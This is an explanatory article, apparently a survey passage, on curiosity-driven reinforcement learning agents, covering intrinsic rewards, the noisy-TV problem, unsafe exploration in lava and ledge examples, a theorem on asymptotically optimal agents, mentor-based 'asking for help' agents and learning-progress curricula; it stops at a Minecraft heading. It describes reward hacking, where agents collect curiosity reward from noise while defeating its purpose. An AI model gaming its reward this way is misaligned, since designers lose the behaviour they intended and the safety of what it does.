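# Steering Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning Agents with Designed Curricula

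## What is a curiosity-driven agent, and what can steer it?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The reward usually comes from a task, such as scoring points in a game or reaching the exit of a maze. A curiosity-driven agent works wholly or partly for a different reward, which it computes from how new its observations are, how wrong its predictions were, or how much it has recently learned. The idea dates from the early 1990s, and researchers use it mainly to make agents explore when task rewards are scarce. One drawback is that a reward for novelty can lead the agent into danger, because it does not account for whether a new place is safe.

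People can try to keep such an agent from unsafe actions by choosing the order of its tasks or limiting where it explores. However, most experiments on ordering tasks for safety used agents that learned from a task reward alone, and the results may not hold for curious agents. The two kinds of reward therefore need separate names. The designer attaches extrinsic reward to the task, while the agent computes intrinsic reward, or the curiosity bonus, for itself.

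### Reward, return and the curiosity bonus

*Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning* (Forestier, Mollard and Oudeyer, 2017) describes a wheeled robot that drives among walls and can push a ball. The robot's state consists of its position and speed, the ball's position and speed, and the distances to the walls. Each action sets the motors. After each action, the environment changes to a new state, with probabilities the agent doesn't initially know, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The agent's policy, written π, is the rule that picks an action in each state. Here it is a neural network that takes sensor readings as input and outputs motor speeds. Researchers call this whole setup a Markov decision process.

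Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, which is the sum of all rewards with later ones counting for less:

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + … ]

E stands for the average over random outcomes, and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts a little over a third as much as the same reward now.

Curiosity enters through the reward at each step, which becomes a sum:

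r = r_e + η·r_i

Here r_e is the extrinsic reward, r_i the intrinsic reward, and η a weight the designer sets. The agent is an ordinary task learner when η is zero and purely curious when r_e is absent. In *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) point out that maximizing this sum is a different problem from the original task. If the intrinsic reward never fades, the policy that earns the most total reward may not be the one that does the task best. Designers can therefore shrink η during training or look for an intrinsic reward that fades by itself.

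Methods differ mainly in how they define r_i. A visit-count bonus is larger in situations the agent has rarely met. One example is 1/N, where N is the number of times the agent has taken this action in this state. A prediction-error bonus requires the agent to train a model of its surroundings, and equals the distance between what the model predicted and what then happened. Information gain is how much an observation reduces the agent's uncertainty about how the environment works, measured as the entropy of the agent's beliefs before the observation minus the entropy after it. Learning progress is the recent improvement in the agent's predictions or in its success at a task, so the reward falls to zero once the agent stops improving.

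Empowerment differs from the other intrinsic rewards because it rewards control rather than novelty. It is the largest amount of information that the agent's choice of action can carry about the next state. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) gives the example of a grid's central cell, where each of four moves leads with certainty to a different cell, so empowerment is 2 bits. If every move led to the same cell, it would be zero.

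The choice among these strongly affects behaviour. In *From Curiosity to Competence*, Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025) put agents with no task reward into a small grid of ordinary floor, slippery ice and lava. Empowerment is low on the ice because the agent cannot control where it ends up, while novelty depends only on how often the agent has visited a cell. Among simple agents that kept explicit counts of state transitions, the one seeking information gain discovered the most of the grid, and the one seeking only empowerment stayed where it started.

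### Rare rewards and the noisy television

The case for a curiosity bonus is strongest when almost no action earns a reward. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards et al., 2018) tested an agent in a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room farthest from the goal and received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. With this extrinsic reward alone, it never found the goal in any trial. Its return was always zero, so training had no signal for improving the policy. With a prediction-error bonus added, the agent typically learned to reach the goal every time. The bonus is high in rooms that are unfamiliar to the agent's model and falls as the predictions improve, so the agent keeps exploring new rooms until it happens to reach the goal.

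The same researchers also trained agents on curiosity alone, with no extrinsic reward, in 54 environments. With one version of the curiosity bonus, these agents scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games, though in some games curious agents did worse than random ones. Burda and colleagues suspect that the agents did well largely because game designers tend to put new sights where the player should go next. If so, the arrangement of an environment can direct a curious agent without any change to its reward, which is the kind of effect a designed curriculum for such agents depends on.

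The best-known failure of curiosity is the "noisy TV" problem. An agent's prediction can be wrong because the agent has seen too little (epistemic uncertainty, which more data reduces) or because the outcome is random (aleatoric uncertainty, which more data cannot reduce). A bonus for raw prediction error rewards both, so an agent watching white noise on a screen can collect reward indefinitely. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) observes that repeatedly flipping a coin would have the same effect. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) classes this as reward hacking, in which a policy earns the reward as written but defeats its purpose. Burda and colleagues tested the problem by putting a television in their maze and giving the agent an action that changed the channel. Learning slowed drastically, though in long runs the agents sometimes still learned to reach the goal consistently.

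*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) measured the damage in a cleaner setting, a 30-by-30 grid with no task reward. In one half of the grid, each cell always showed the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels, which an agent could learn. In the other half, the pixels changed at random on every visit. After 35,000 steps, the model of an agent rewarded for prediction error had an average error of 7.11 on the learnable half. Guessing 0.5 for every pixel gives an error of about 7.07, so this agent had in effect learned nothing. The model of an agent that moved at random had an error of 2.35.

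A natural fix is to reward the agent for the drop in the model's error after each update, since the error should not drop on pure noise. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) recounts that Jürgen Schmidhuber, who introduced curiosity rewards of this kind, proposed this fix as early as 1991. In Bhaskara and Wang's grid, its result of 2.94 was a large improvement but still worse than random wandering. It fell short because a single observation gives a very unreliable estimate of how much a model has improved. Bhaskara and Wang therefore trained a second network to estimate the error that will remain however long training lasts, and rewarded the agent only for error above that level, which lowered the result to 1.86. Their grid has no obstacles, which favors random wandering, so the comparison with chance should not carry much weight in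 other environments. The ranking of the curiosity rewards against one another is more informative. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, also add a second network, which predicts the error of the model before its last update. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that without the averaging this network provides, the reward can turn negative even when the agent has learned something. With it, their agents saw more of a noisy maze and scored higher in noisy Atari games than agents with earlier bonuses.

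Another fix computes the bonus only from features of the scene that the agent can affect. It fails when the agent can decide when a random picture changes but can't control what appears. *CIG* (2026) uses this setup as a test. Reversing the sign of the reward, so that the agent avoids surprise, doesn't work either. Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, describe the "dark room" failure, in which an agent that minimises surprise ends up doing nothing. In a static maze, for example, it can stand still.

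An agent that maximises a curiosity reward perfectly can still explore poorly. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) proves this for several common rewards, using the example of a machine with an alarm that will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice. It can inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but leaves a display switched off, or it can keep the display on and watch it produce random digits and colours by a rule the agent already knows. Inspection is more informative, yet policies that exactly maximise particular count-based (over a long enough run), surprise-based and empowerment rewards all choose the display. Information gain does better in one form. When there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent gives each some prior probability,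 the undiscounted total of information gained is always higher for the more informative policy. This guarantee does not cover discounted rewards or infinite sets of possible worlds. A designer who adds a curiosity reward therefore has to find out what behaviour maximises that particular reward in the environment at hand.

### Agents that set their own goals

Some agents go a step further and invent their own tasks. An autotelic agent sets its own goals and practises them. Forestier and colleagues' robot works in this way: before an attempt it draws a goal g, say a shift of the ball by a certain distance in a certain direction, and afterwards it scores itself by comparing g with the shift d that it achieved:

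R = exp(−‖g − d‖²)

The score is 1 for a perfect push and close to 0 for a bad miss. Richer goals add terms for keeping away from the walls and saving energy. Because the robot computes these scores itself, it can rescore an old attempt against any other goal. If it tried to push the ball right but sent it left, it can still learn something about pushing left. Some goals are impossible. For example, the robot may aim to move the ball by 100 units in each direction when the ball can travel only inside a 10 by 10 square, and nobody tells it about this limit beforehand. Choosing goals by learning progress is one way to avoid wasting effort on impossible goals.

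In *Subjective functions*, Gershman (2025) uses two levels of policy to distinguish curiosity-driven agents from ordinary reinforcement learning agents. An upper policy picks a goal based on the agent's internal state, and a lower policy pursues it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a person sets the goal. The agent's choice still has limits. In Forestier and colleagues' experiments, the engineers defined the space of possible goals, and the robot could not choose a goal outside it.

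Researchers call an environment open-ended when it has no fixed list of tasks and new things to learn keep appearing. The pen with one ball is not open-ended, because a robot that had mastered every possible push would have nothing left to learn there. It would become open-ended if the ball could knock over blocks, the robot could pile the blocks into ramps leading to other pens, and other robots in those pens were learning and rearranging things too. Nobody could then inspect all the tasks in advance, whereas the hazards of the single pen are few enough to list in full.

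### Curricula, constraints and the designer's choices

A curriculum is a sequence of distributions over tasks, p₁, p₂, …, p_K. In stage k, the agent trains on tasks drawn at random from p_k. For the robot, p₁ might place the ball near the middle of the pen, p₂ might place it anywhere, and p₃ might place it mostly beside a flight of stairs. If each distribution contains a single task, the curriculum is a plain list of lessons. A curriculum is designed if people set the sequence, or the rule that produces it, for some purpose. A program that picks the next task based on the agent's results therefore produces a designed curriculum if people wrote its rule with, say, safety in mind. The order of practice that emerges from an autotelic agent's own choices is also a curriculum, though people may have designed only the space of goals.

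A constraint works differently. In a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) each step yields, besides the reward r, a cost c that measures harm, such as 1 for every collision with a wall. The agent has to solve

maximise over π: E[ Σ γᵗ·r(sₜ, aₜ) ]  subject to  E[ Σ γᵗ·c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ D

where sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, and D is the safety budget, the amount of expected cost that the designer will accept. The reward may be extrinsic, intrinsic or the sum of the two. The limit applies to an average. If D is 2 and one ignores discounting, a robot that has nine clean runs and then hits the wall twenty times in the tenth is exactly within its budget. Only a budget of zero rules out every policy that has some chance of a collision.

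It is tempting to do without the constraint and simply subtract a penalty from the reward. But if a collision costs 5 points and opens up a view worth 6 in curiosity, then colliding is the better choice for the agent. In a CMDP no amount of reward buys cost beyond D. (The combined reward r_e + η·r_i has a constrained reading as well, which Caron and colleagues give, but there the constraint is a minimum amount of intrinsic reward and so guarantees exploration. It does nothing to limit harm.)

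A designer can therefore change what the agent finds rewarding, which tasks it meets, and which actions or states are off limits. Changing the reward means choosing the form of r_i, its weight, and the features from which the agent computes it. If novelty depends only on where the ball is, the robot earns no bonus for inspecting the stairs, although it may still discover that the ball moves in interesting ways when it falls down them. Changing the tasks keeps the reward formula the same but changes the experience used to compute it. Past tasks therefore affect what a curious agent finds rewarding, which is not true of an agent with only a task reward. After months in a pen without stairs, the robot will find everything in the pen familiar, and the stairs will be the newest thing in sight when they appear.

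Designers can restrict an agent's actions or states with a budget, as in a CMDP, or with a hard barrier that removes forbidden actions from the agent's options before it chooses. A hard barrier works regardless of the reward, but a person or detector has to know which actions to forbid, and in an open-ended environment that list is never complete.

All of these measures can serve two different aims, safety during training and safety after it. The constraint in a CMDP applies to a policy, and an agent runs through a great many policies before training ends. Researchers count the harm along the way as constraint violation regret, the cost above the budget summed over training:

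Σₖ max(0, C(πₖ) − D)

Here πₖ is the policy in the k-th training episode and C(πₖ) is its expected cost. A robot that hits the wall five hundred times in its first week and never again is unsafe during training but safe afterwards. This may not matter in a simulator, but it does with a physical robot unless the environment is ergodic, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other and so can undo every mistake. A robot can also be safe during training but unsafe afterwards. If it trains behind a barrier that keeps it from falling down the stairs, it may never learn to avoid them.

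## Why does free exploration lead to unsafe actions?

Suppose a robot's only reward is a count-based bonus of 1/√n, where n is the number of times it has visited a place, including the current visit. It stands where a corridor meets a ledge. Its hundredth visit to the corridor would earn a reward of 0.1, while its first visit to the ledge would earn 1. The robot steps onto the ledge because the reward there is ten times as large. An agent with only a task reward may also end up on the ledge while trying actions at random, but it gets no bonus for going there.

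Suppose now that the ledge does harm with probability 0.2, because the robot falls off it one time in five, and that the designer subtracts a penalty P for each fall. The expected payoff of a first visit becomes 1 − 0.2·P, and the corridor is the better choice only if

1 − 0.2·P < 0.1, that is, P > 4.5

A designer who knew the risk could set the penalty P at 5, but if the risk were one in a hundred, the same calculation would require a penalty above 90. A worse problem is that the robot doesn't know the risk. The penalty affects its choice only through its estimate of how often it will fall, and it has no data on that until its first fall, which takes five visits on average. The robot can learn from that fall if it can climb back up, but not if the fall destroys it.

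Waiting for the bonus to wear off doesn't help much. Without a penalty, the ledge gives more reward than the corridor for the first 99 visits, and the robot has only an 11% chance of making even ten visits without falling. A second ledge further along counts as a new place, so the bonus there starts at 1 again.

The bonus for exploring may even stay high in dangerous states. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* describes an agent that played Atari games for points plus a bonus for unfamiliar screens. Once it had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often kept returning to hazards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, it jumped back and forth over a moving skull, stepped in between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. It behaved similarly in *Pitfall!*. The paper's tentative explanation is that dangerous states are difficult to reach, so the agent has seen few of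 them compared with safer ones. The researchers observed the behavior by watching the agent play and did not test the explanation.

### Curiosity and control in a grid with lava

Mantiuk and colleagues' grid of ice and lava allows a more careful comparison, because they counted deaths as well as discoveries. Lava kills the agent and ends the episode. The agent starts in a corner and must leave through a bottleneck of walls and lava. It can then reach a larger area either by a shortcut across the ice, where it slips at random, or by a longer, more reliable route. All the agents explored using only intrinsic reward, and the simple count-based ones had five runs of 10,000 steps each.

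The information-gain agent discovered the most states, but its exploration also led to deaths. It kept returning to the ice to improve its predictions of where it would slide, and some of the slides ended in lava. Mantiuk and colleagues conclude that information gain often rewards pure randomness in practice, although in theory it shouldn't. The empowerment agent stayed where it started and never died. An agent given the sum of the two rewards explored most of the grid, avoided the ice once it had learned that it had little control there, and discovered more states per death.

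The results were less clear with Dreamer, an agent that learns its own internal model of the world from images. In a million steps, the empowerment-driven version explored its starting corner but never got through the bottleneck, and combining rewards helped less. Mantiuk and colleagues then built four simpler kinds of grid, either harmful or harmless and either predictable or random. They trained Dreamer on intrinsic reward alone, then tested it in new layouts on extrinsic reward alone. Novelty and information gain did better in the predictable grids, and empowerment in the random ones. Combinations of information gain and empowerment generally did at least as well as either reward alone.

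In random grids, the information-gain agent fixated on walls that moved unpredictably, as it would on a noisy television. The novelty agent earned its bonus without going anywhere, because small changes in its internal model made familiar scenes count as new. The empowerment agent settled in an open area when the grid was predictable, but in random grids it had to keep moving to stay in control. No single bonus was therefore both safe and thorough in every grid, though these results come from small grids.

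The choice of bonus clearly affects how often an agent dies. But even with the combined reward, the agent avoided the ice only after it had learned what the ice did, and an agent that died got another episode to learn in.

### How resets hide the problem

A grid with lava isn't ergodic if death is permanent, since the agent can't undo stepping into the lava. If the simulator restarts the agent after each death, the grid is effectively ergodic, and the agent loses at most the rest of one episode when it dies.

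Much of the theory of reinforcement learning assumes that an agent can recover from its mistakes. Theorists usually judge an algorithm by its regret, which is the reward the best policy would have collected minus the reward the agent did collect. (Constraint violation regret, by contrast, adds up harm.) They look for algorithms whose regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, so that the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. This is impossible to guarantee if the environment may contain a trap, as *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) shows with two environments. In the first, action a gives a reward of 1 at every step, while action b leads to a state that gives 0 forever. In the second, a and b are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can only find out by acting, and one wrong action leaves it with no reward from then on. Every algorithm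 therefore fails in at least one of the two environments.

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this dilemma the "Heaven or Hell" problem and list the ways theorists avoid it. Some assume that the agent can always get back to where it was, and some reset it periodically. Others make a less obvious assumption by measuring regret from the agent's current position. Under that measure, an agent that has entered Hell counts as a success from then on, because no policy could do better there. Kosoy adds that algorithms designed to satisfy such forgiving guarantees in sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they include a phase of random exploration.

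Traps matter for a spacecraft or a surgical robot, Kosoy's examples, if no simulation captures all the details of the physical world, but not when the traps exist only in software.

### The theorem of Cohen, Catt and Hutter

Exploration can still be dangerous when the agent doesn't have to make up for early mistakes and only has to eventually do as well as possible from wherever it has ended up. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved that if an agent is guaranteed to meet this requirement in every environment, and the real environment satisfies one further assumption, then with probability 1 the agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", in a sense they define.

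At each step of their model, the agent picks an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The environment never restarts. It may depend on the whole history of the interaction, and it can be anything whose probabilities a computer program could calculate to any desired precision. Write hₜ for the history up to step t. The value V_π(hₜ) is the discounted future reward that policy π can expect after that history, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and V*(hₜ) is the highest value that any policy could have from the same point. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment,

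V*(hₜ) − V_π(hₜ) → 0 as t → ∞, with probability 1

Strong asymptotic optimality requires the gap between the value of the optimal policy and the value of the agent's policy to approach zero. Both values are calculated from the same history, so a broken robot at the foot of a cliff satisfies the condition, because even the optimal policy could do no better from there. Weak asymptotic optimality requires only that the gap approach zero on average over time.

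The further assumption, No Heaven, is that no course of action in the real environment has a value approaching 1, meaning the agent can't secure near-perfect rewards for the rest of time. It still allows occasional perfect rewards, even infinitely many.

These two premises imply that the agent must keep trying everything. Suppose a robot keeps returning to a certain ledge forever but jumps off it only five times in total. Imagine a second world identical to the real one until the sixth jump, after which every reward is perfect. The robot's experience fits both worlds equally well, since they differ only after a jump it never makes. In the second world, the robot could have a value of 1 each time it stands at the ledge. Its actual policy is worth less, and No Heaven keeps the gap V* − V_π from shrinking to zero. But the guarantee covers every computable world, including the second one if the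 real one is computable, so the robot must jump a sixth time. A third world, where perfect rewards begin after the seventh jump, forces a seventh, and so on without end. The same reasoning applies to any computable behaviour of any fixed length, starting from any recognisable situation that keeps recurring.

The rest is probability. Take any event E, and suppose that some recognisable situation keeps recurring from which a certain computable policy, followed for k steps, would bring about E with probability at least ε. The agent will follow that policy from that situation infinitely often. The probability that E has still not happened after N separate attempts is at most

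(1 − ε)^N

which goes to zero as N grows. At ε = 0.01 it is about 37% after 100 attempts and about 0.004% after 1,000. The only way for E never to happen is for the opportunities to stop. Every event therefore either happens or becomes inaccessible. For weakly optimal agents, the second possibility is that the opportunities become too rare to make up any fixed share of the agent's time.

The argument applies equally if E is something good. The paper's title comes from letting E be the agent's own destruction. If destruction instead becomes inaccessible, Cohen and colleagues call the agent incapacitated. They concede that this word wouldn't suit a chess program, which has no means of destroying itself. An advanced agent in the real world, however, would have to lose many ordinary abilities before it could no longer destroy itself.

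The result covers three theoretical agents that had already met the standard, even without the No Heaven assumption. One explores by Thompson sampling, repeatedly drawing a possible world from its current beliefs and acting for a while as if that world were real. It has no curiosity bonus, so the theorem applies to thorough exploration in general, not just to curiosity. The other two, BayesExp and Inq, explore to gain information.

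*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) introduced Inq, the clearest case of a curious agent to which the theorem applies. Inq usually maximises expected extrinsic reward, but sometimes takes a step of an "expedition", an m-step plan that it expects to be maximally informative. The probability of exploring rises with the expected information gain, and it tends to zero because there is only a finite amount to learn. This decline does not guarantee that the agent eventually becomes safe, because exploration can become ever rarer without stopping. An agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t will have explored about 14 times on average after a million steps and about 21 times after a billion, and the expected count grows without limit.

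These numbers also show that the theorem implies little about any particular length of time. It concerns what happens eventually, which may be long after a given robot has stopped working. More importantly, it applies only to agents guaranteed to reach the optimum in all computable worlds, and practically no curious agent that people train has that guarantee. A neural network with a novelty bonus lacks it, so the proof doesn't imply that the agent will keep jumping off ledges. An agent with only intrinsic reward falls outside the theorem's definitions, in which reward comes from the environment.

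The theorem also doesn't cover agents that stop exploring. AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises its expected reward averaged over all computable worlds, is not asymptotically optimal, and Cohen and colleagues use a simplified version of it to show why. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other either gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, or gives 0 forever, and the agent initially assigns "forever" a probability of one half. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start is worth about 0.59, against 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability of "forever" rises to 102/103. Trying again is then worth at most about 0.46, so the agent never does. It may be missing the higher reward, but given the theorem, Cohen and colleagues find its behaviour reasonable. One of them recalls wondering as a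 child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, and it bothered him that his caution might make him miss out all his life.

For practical curious agents, then, the evidence of danger comes from the ledge calculation and experiments like the one with lava. The theorem shows that nobody can build an agent that is sure both to become optimal everywhere by its own exploration and to stay alive and capable in a world where fatal accidents remain possible.

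### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent named Mentee, which gives up the guarantee of optimality and never explores by itself. When it needs to explore, it hands control to a mentor, who might be a person or an existing agent that people already trust. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest expected reward under its current beliefs.

The difficult part is deciding when to hand control to the mentor. Mentee starts with a probability for each possible environment and for each policy the mentor might be following. At every step, it calculates how much it expects to learn about both by letting the mentor act for one step, two steps, and so on. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to defer. Mentee is an unusual curiosity-driven agent because it uses expected information gain to decide when to explore but leaves the choice of exploratory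 actions to the mentor.

Two guarantees hold if Mentee doesn't become ever more far-sighted: its probability of deferring to the mentor goes to zero, and in the limit its policy is worth at least as much as the mentor's. The first holds because Mentee starts with finite uncertainty. If it kept deferring with some fixed probability, it would keep expecting to learn a fixed amount, and would eventually have learned more than there was to know. The second holds because, once little remains to learn from the mentor, Mentee can accurately predict what the mentor's policy would earn, so it would detect if its own policy were earning less.

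Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee in a 10-by-10 grid with walls, dispensers that gave 1 point with probability 0.75, and traps that took away 30 points at every step forever. Each cell held a trap with probability 0.2. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward on average than Inq, BayesExp, the Thompson sampling agent and the mentor itself, while deferring to the mentor on about 7% of steps. The other learning agents explored until they fell into traps. The mentor was useless at collecting rewards and contributed only its knowledge of which cells to avoid. This was enough for Mentee to do better, but the world was very small and the mentor had perfect knowledge of its only hazard.

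Mentee's exploration is only as safe as its mentor, and when Mentee exploits what it has learned, it may generalise badly and fall into a trap that the mentor would have avoided. Cohen and colleagues also consider a mentor who watches the agent and blocks dangerous actions. They prefer this approach when the mentor can recognise danger as it arises, but they doubt that the mentor always can. In a complex environment, a person may avoid a disastrous sequence of actions only because nobody would think of trying it, and might not recognise the danger when an agent began to carry it out.

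### When to ask for help

Mentee reverses the usual effect of curiosity. An unfamiliar place attracts the robot in the ledge example, whereas Mentee hands over control when its expected information gain is high. Several other researchers have also proposed that agents ask for help when something is unfamiliar. Their agents have no curiosity bonus, so the results show what is possible in principle with a mentor, but not how a curious agent would behave with one.

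Kosoy's advisor must never take an action that destroys long-term value, and in each state it must take an optimal action with at least some small probability. The agent keeps a finite list of hypotheses about the environment and the advisor. It picks one at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take the same action under every hypothesis it hasn't discarded. If so, the action must be safe. If not, the agent lets the advisor choose and learns from the choice. The agent's regret grows as its planning horizon to the power 3/4, and the number of times it delegates grows as the horizon to the power 1/4. At a horizon of 10,000 steps, this means a regret of about 1,000 and about 10 delegations, ignoring constants that may be very large. The agent can end up much better than its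 advisor, but the proof covers only environments with finitely many states and a finite set of hypotheses.

Real agents rarely meet the same state twice, so they have to judge whether a new situation resembles an old one. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) assumes "local generalisation", meaning that if the mentor's action was safe in one situation, it is nearly as safe in a similar one. The paper also replaces the usual sum of rewards with the product of the probabilities of avoiding catastrophe at each step, which gives the probability of avoiding it throughout. This objective is much more demanding, since an agent that is 99.9% safe at every step has only about a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe for 1,000 steps.

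Their first result is that, in the worst case, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe over a long enough period unless it keeps asking the mentor at a rate that doesn't fall to zero. This holds even if the mentor would never cause one. To show this, they divide the possible situations into many small sections, so that learning the right action in one section doesn't help the agent choose in the others. An agent that asks too rarely has to guess in most of them. Each wrong guess carries only a small risk, but the risks accumulate. Their second result is that the agent's extra risk compared with the mentor and its rate of asking can both go to zero, if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an ordinary learning algorithm could learn when mistakes are harmless. The algorithm learns to predict the mentor and usually acts on the prediction. It asks when the present situation is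 too far from every earlier one in which it asked and the mentor took the predicted action.

This covers avoiding catastrophe but not earning a reward, and an agent could often avoid catastrophe by doing nothing. In 2025, Plaut and colleagues covered reward as well. They compare the agent with a mentor who starts from the same state and then acts independently, so if the agent enters Hell while the mentor reaches Heaven, the mistake adds to the agent's regret at every later step. Under similar assumptions, their algorithm still brings the average regret and the rate of asking the mentor for help down to zero, without resets and with infinitely many possible states. As far as they know, nobody had proved this before.

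The price is a great deal of asking. Both the regret and the number of requests grow roughly as

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

where T is the number of steps and n the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. Ignoring constants, an agent in a one-dimensional world would ask about 32,000 times in a million steps. With ten dimensions it would ask more than 500,000 times, and a camera image has thousands of dimensions. The algorithm also needs a perfect measure of how far one state is from another, and it learns only from the mentor. It can't learn from its own near misses, in the way that a person who has had serious food poisoning takes more care afterwards. Plaut and colleagues say themselves that it isn't ready for practical use, though they expect that some initial data would reduce the amount of asking.

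A mentor may not be available. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that can either follow an existing policy or do nothing. Doing nothing always gives a reward of 0 and teaches the agent nothing. Following the policy gives a reward of at most 1, but the reward can be arbitrarily negative. The agent knows that the policy works in familiar situations and that the reward can change only gradually as situations become less familiar. If very unfamiliar situations are common enough, an agent that always acts at the first opportunity, as standard exploration algorithms do, can have infinite expected regret from that one decision. Their cautious algorithm acts only within a trusted region around familiar situations, and stops acting in parts of that region where evidence shows that acting is harmful. Its average regret goes to zero if the situations it meets come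 independently from one fixed distribution, but it works well only when a few numbers are enough to describe a situation. It also requires that doing nothing be safe, which it is not for an agent driving a car on a motorway.

Caution fails when every situation is far from anything familiar to the agent. Liaw and Plaut prove that no algorithm can then guarantee that its average regret approaches zero, because the agent has nowhere safe to start learning and can only abstain forever. The order of experience therefore matters, and a designer who controls it can start with situations close to those the agent already handles well.

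Cohen and colleagues observe that parents do something similar. For years, parents try to keep a child's surroundings nearly ergodic, so that the child may break an arm but not a neck. By the time supervision ends, the child should know enough to recognise which unknown things are too dangerous to investigate. Cohen and colleagues suggest that artificial agents may also need a theory of "parenting", but they don't offer one.

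## Can a sequence of tasks decide what a curious agent learns?

An agent that sets its own goals already follows a curriculum, though perhaps a poor one if many of the goals are impossible. A common remedy is to choose goals by learning progress, so that the agent practises whatever it is getting better at. Designers write this rule and usually the list of goals too, so they can steer the agent by changing either.

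### Practising where progress is fastest

In *CURIOUS*, Colas, Fournier and colleagues (2019) applied this rule to a simulated robot arm with two cubes on a table. The arm could attempt four kinds of goal: moving its gripper to a point, pushing a cube to a place on the table, lifting a cube to a point in the air, and stacking one cube on the other. The agent received no extrinsic reward. It scored its own attempts, giving 0 when the outcome matched the goal and −1 when it didn't, which makes it autotelic.

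To measure its progress, the agent used about a tenth of its episodes to test itself on randomly chosen goals. Its competence at one kind of goal was the proportion of successes in its latest tests, say the last 50. Its learning progress, LP, was that proportion minus the proportion in the 50 tests before. With N kinds of goal, the probability of practising kind i was

pᵢ = ε/N + (1 − ε)·|LPᵢ| / (|LP₁| + … + |LP_N|)

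The designer sets ε, a number between 0 and 1. The agent spreads a fraction ε of its practice evenly over all the goals, so that it keeps trying those that look hopeless and checking those it has mastered. It divides the rest in proportion to |LP|, the absolute value of its progress, so goals at which it is getting worse also get more practice.

Suppose ε is 0 and the agent has three goals. Its success rate rises from 0.95 to 0.96 on an easy goal and from 0.30 to 0.50 on a medium one, and stays at 0 on an impossible one. The progress values are 0.01, 0.20 and 0, totaling 0.21. The agent therefore gives 0.01/0.21, or about 5%, of its practice to the easy goal, about 95% to the medium goal and none to the impossible one. When it stops improving at the medium goal, its practice shifts to whatever has become learnable.

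In the run that Colas and colleagues describe in detail, the arm learned to reach, then push, then lift and finally stack, although nobody had prescribed that order. They also compared the learning-progress rule with choosing goals at random. The rule's advantage grew as they added up to seven impossible goals, which involved pushing cubes that were out of the arm's reach and moved at random. An agent that chooses evenly among four possible and seven impossible goals spends only 36% of its practice on the possible ones.

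Another test imitated a faulty sensor by shifting where the agent perceived one of the cubes. Success at pushing that cube collapsed, and because the fall registered as a large change, the agent practised pushing it again. Agents using learning progress regained 95% of their earlier performance after 43,000 episodes, compared with 78,000 for agents choosing at random.

The rule chose what the arm practised, but only from a list that Colas and colleagues had written by hand. Because the agent averages over many tests, it also keeps practising goals for a while after mastering them and is slow to notice new ones it could learn.

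### When the fastest progress is dangerous

Colas and colleagues sum up the instruction to such an agent as "do whatever you want, but be curious", and the formula that implements it has no term for harm. Suppose the robot in the three-goal example discovers a fourth goal, rolling its ball along the top of a flight of stairs, and its success there rises from 0.20 to 0.50. Its progress of 0.30 brings the total to 0.51. The shares of practice become about 2% for the easy goal, 39% for the medium goal, 0% for the impossible goal and

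0.30 / 0.51 ≈ 59%

for the stairs. The robot now spends most of its time at the most dangerous place it knows, because that is where it is learning fastest.

A fall affects these numbers only if it counts as a failure, and even then not by much. If one attempt in five ends in a fall however skilled the robot becomes, its success rate can't exceed 0.80, but the rise from 0.20 to 0.80 still counts as progress. Once success stops rising, the robot practices on the stairs less often but doesn't stop. With four goals and ε at 0.2, at least one attempt in twenty is still on the stairs. If one in five of those ends in a fall, the robot falls there at least once per hundred attempts overall, for as long as training lasts.

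As with the faulty sensor, if a fall bends the robot's gripper, its success at pushing drops and it practises pushing more. This helps it adapt to the damage, but the rule doesn't make it practise less on the stairs where it fell.

This reasoning is only arithmetic, and the arm experiment can't confirm it because the table had no hazards. But the arithmetic shows that a designer would have to act before the agent compares the goals, for example by deleting the stairs goal from the list or multiplying its progress by a small number. Both require a person or a program to judge the goals by something other than how fast the agent is improving.

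### Collecting items in Minecraft

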